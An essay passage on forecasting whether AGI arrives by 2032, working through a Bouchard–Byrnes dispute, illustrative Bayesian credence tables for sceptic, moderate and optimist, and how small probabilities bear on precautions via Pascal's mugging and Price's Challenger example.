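### A dispute about the next seven years

Yarrow Bouchard gave an unusually precise near-zero estimate in an online post in October 2025, putting the chance of AGI by 2032 well below 0.1 per cent. Bouchard considered it less likely than Jill Stein of the small Green Party winning the American presidency in 2028. Bouchard was more than 95 per cent confident of this.

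The estimate is about a date and covers every kind of AI, so it isn't an estimate of whether language models could ever become AGI. Bouchard doubts that they will, and so does Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who challenged the post in its comments.

Most of Bouchard's reasons were about language models. Bouchard said the models made mistakes that a generally intelligent system wouldn't make, did badly at practical work, and were running short of training data. If all of that is true, AGI by 2032 would have to come from another approach, and Bouchard called it extremely unlikely that a new idea could become a working AGI within seven years.

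Byrnes disputed that last step. In 2018, modern language models existed in little more than a paper or two. Seven years later they were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost nobody in 2018 would have believed. He added that the right idea might already be ten years old and still obscure. He would not have objected to an estimate below 20 per cent, but saw no way to justify one below 0.1 per cent.

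Bouchard answered with slower examples. By Bouchard's count, 41 years passed between backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, and the network that transformed image recognition. LeCun, too, expected his own research programme to need at least a decade. Bouchard also pointed out that language models had not become AGI in their seven years, and concluded that nobody knows which comparison is right.

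Byrnes has the better argument about the number. If nobody knows how long a new idea would take, we can't be almost certain that it would take more than seven years. But his one fast example doesn't make seven years likely. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the right idea already exists or will appear very soon, and a 10 per cent chance that developers could then turn it into AGI by 2032. Multiplying these gives 3 per cent, which is low but at least 30 times Bouchard's figure.

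Bouchard's two figures are also hard to combine. Someone who is 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 0.1 per cent leaves a 5 per cent possibility that it is higher. Even if the chance were zero when that person is right, the overall probability would stay below 0.1 per cent only if the chance when they are wrong averaged less than 2 per cent. If it averaged 10 per cent, the overall probability would be at least 0.5 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, it could average almost 10 per cent, so Bouchard's position is possible but needs more than 95 per cent confidence.

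Evidence for a confident forecast can disappear quickly. In the discussion, Bouchard noted that the best AI systems scored below 30 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but nine months later Claude Opus 5 scored over 90 per cent. That improvement doesn't show that AGI will arrive by 2032.

### Putting the numbers together

The evidence about language models can be combined in the same way. The table uses the middle definition of AGI, which requires full marks on all ten abilities, and sets no deadline. All the inputs are illustrative. The sceptic and the optimist are imaginary, and the person in between uses figures close to those that seemed reasonable for each kind of evidence.

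Each person starts with a credence based on expert opinion and past failures. They convert it to odds, then multiply by likelihood ratios for progress since early 2025, including the ARC-AGI results and the scaling trends, and for missing abilities, especially lasting memory. For reading B, the person in between multiplies by 3 for the ARC-AGI results, by 1.5 for the scaling trends, and by 1/3 for missing abilities. The last ratio is no lower than 1/3 because experts already knew that most of these abilities were missing when they answered the survey.

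Everyone then allows a 10 per cent chance that their calculation is badly wrong. If it is, they use the starting credences of the person in between, which are 1 per cent for reading A, 10 per cent for B and 20 per cent for C.

| Reading and person | Starting credence | Ratio for progress | Ratio for missing abilities | If the calculation is sound | After allowing for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
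| **A**, sceptic | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1/5 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| **A**, in between | 1% | 2 | 1/2 | 1% | 1% |
| **A**, optimist | 5% | 3 | 4/5 | 11% | 10% |
| **B**, sceptic | 2% | 1.5 | 1/5 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| **B**, in between | 10% | 4.5 | 1/3 | 14% | 14% |
| **B**, optimist | 20% | 8 | 1/2 | 50% | 46% |
| **C**, sceptic | 5% | 1.5 | 1/2 | 4% | 5% |
| **C**, in between | 20% | 4 | 4/5 | 44% | 42% |
| **C**, optimist | 50% | 6 | 1 | 86% | 79% |

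In the rows for reading A, the existing model, text in the prompt counts as long-term memory, which makes the definition slightly looser than for B and C. If it didn't count, a model with frozen weights couldn't get full marks, and reading A would have a probability of zero by definition.

The starting credence is the largest source of disagreement. Before allowing for error, the optimist's odds for reading B are about 163 times the sceptic's. Their starting credences account for a factor of about 12, their views of recent progress for about 5, and their views of missing abilities for 2.5. Adopting only the optimist's starting credence would raise the sceptic's calculated probability for B from 0.6 to 7 per cent, while adopting only the optimist's view of recent progress would raise it to about 3 per cent. The two could therefore agree about every new test result and still be far apart, because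 they disagree about how to judge a technology before seeing the results.

The allowance for error matters most to the sceptic. It accounts for about two thirds of the sceptic's 1.5 per cent for reading B, but lowers the optimist's figure only from 50 to 46 per cent. Even if the calculation gave exactly zero, a sceptic would have to be more than 99 per cent sure of it to stay below 0.1 per cent.

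Setting a deadline lowers these figures. The figure for reading C is 42 per cent. If AGI of this kind, assuming it ever comes, had a 40 per cent chance of coming by 2040 at the old pace of research, the probability of it coming by then would be 17 per cent. If the help that language models give to researchers multiplied the odds by 1.5 to 2, the probability would rise to between 23 and 29 per cent.

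### Claims of near-certain success

The formula also applies to very high probabilities, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose an optimist has an argument that makes AGI certain if it is sound. The optimist is 95 per cent sure that the argument is sound and would put the probability of AGI at 50 per cent without it. The result is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 97.5 per cent, which leaves a one in 40 chance of failure. For a result above 99.9 per cent, the optimist would have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure of the argument.

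An argument from scaling trends can't support that much confidence, because the trends might stop or the gains might not carry over to work that is hard to check. When Brockman called it "extremely clear" that AGI was only a couple of years away, he was also predicting a date, which needs even more evidence.

Optimists can also multiply probabilities too freely. They might list ten ways to supply what language models lack, give each a 20 per cent chance of working, and calculate an 89 per cent chance that at least one will. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that one obstacle blocks all ten, the figure falls to 62 per cent. The sceptic's five arguments raise the same problem in reverse, because both calculations assume that the reasons are independent.

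### What a small probability does and doesn't justify

If nearly everything has a probability above zero, it may seem that people must worry about every possible disaster. Philosophers illustrate this problem with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. You can't be certain that the promise is false. If the reward is large enough, it seems worth handing over your wallet even after you multiply the reward by a tiny probability.

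In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) considers this objection to a risk-management principle he defends: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less probable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He is writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, not about whether language models can become AGI. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about the effects of cold weather on its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

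Price accepts that the principle could forbid almost anything if people applied it to every imaginable danger. He thinks that in practice they have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. He also replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A similar reply works for reading B, since even the sceptic's 1.5 per cent is much larger than the chance that the mugger is honest. It wouldn't work for someone who had good reasons to put the probability at one in a billion.

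Someone can also take a possibility seriously and still reject a precaution as too expensive. Suppose reading B would cost $1 trillion and a precaution has a one in ten chance of preventing that loss. The precaution would then save an average of $100 billion if reading B were true, so it is worth taking if the probability of reading B is above the precaution's cost divided by $100 billion. A monitoring programme that costs $10 million is worth funding at any probability above 0.01 per cent, so even the sceptic should support it. A programme that costs $20 billion needs a probability above 20 per cent, so the optimist should support it, but the sceptic and the person in between should not.

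Byrnes warned Bouchard against the opposite mistake of refusing to prepare for a danger because it might not happen. He compared it to leaving a heater next to the curtains because nobody can guarantee that the house will burn down. Moving the heater takes almost no effort, so it makes sense even if a fire is unlikely, but moving to another house would need a much better reason.
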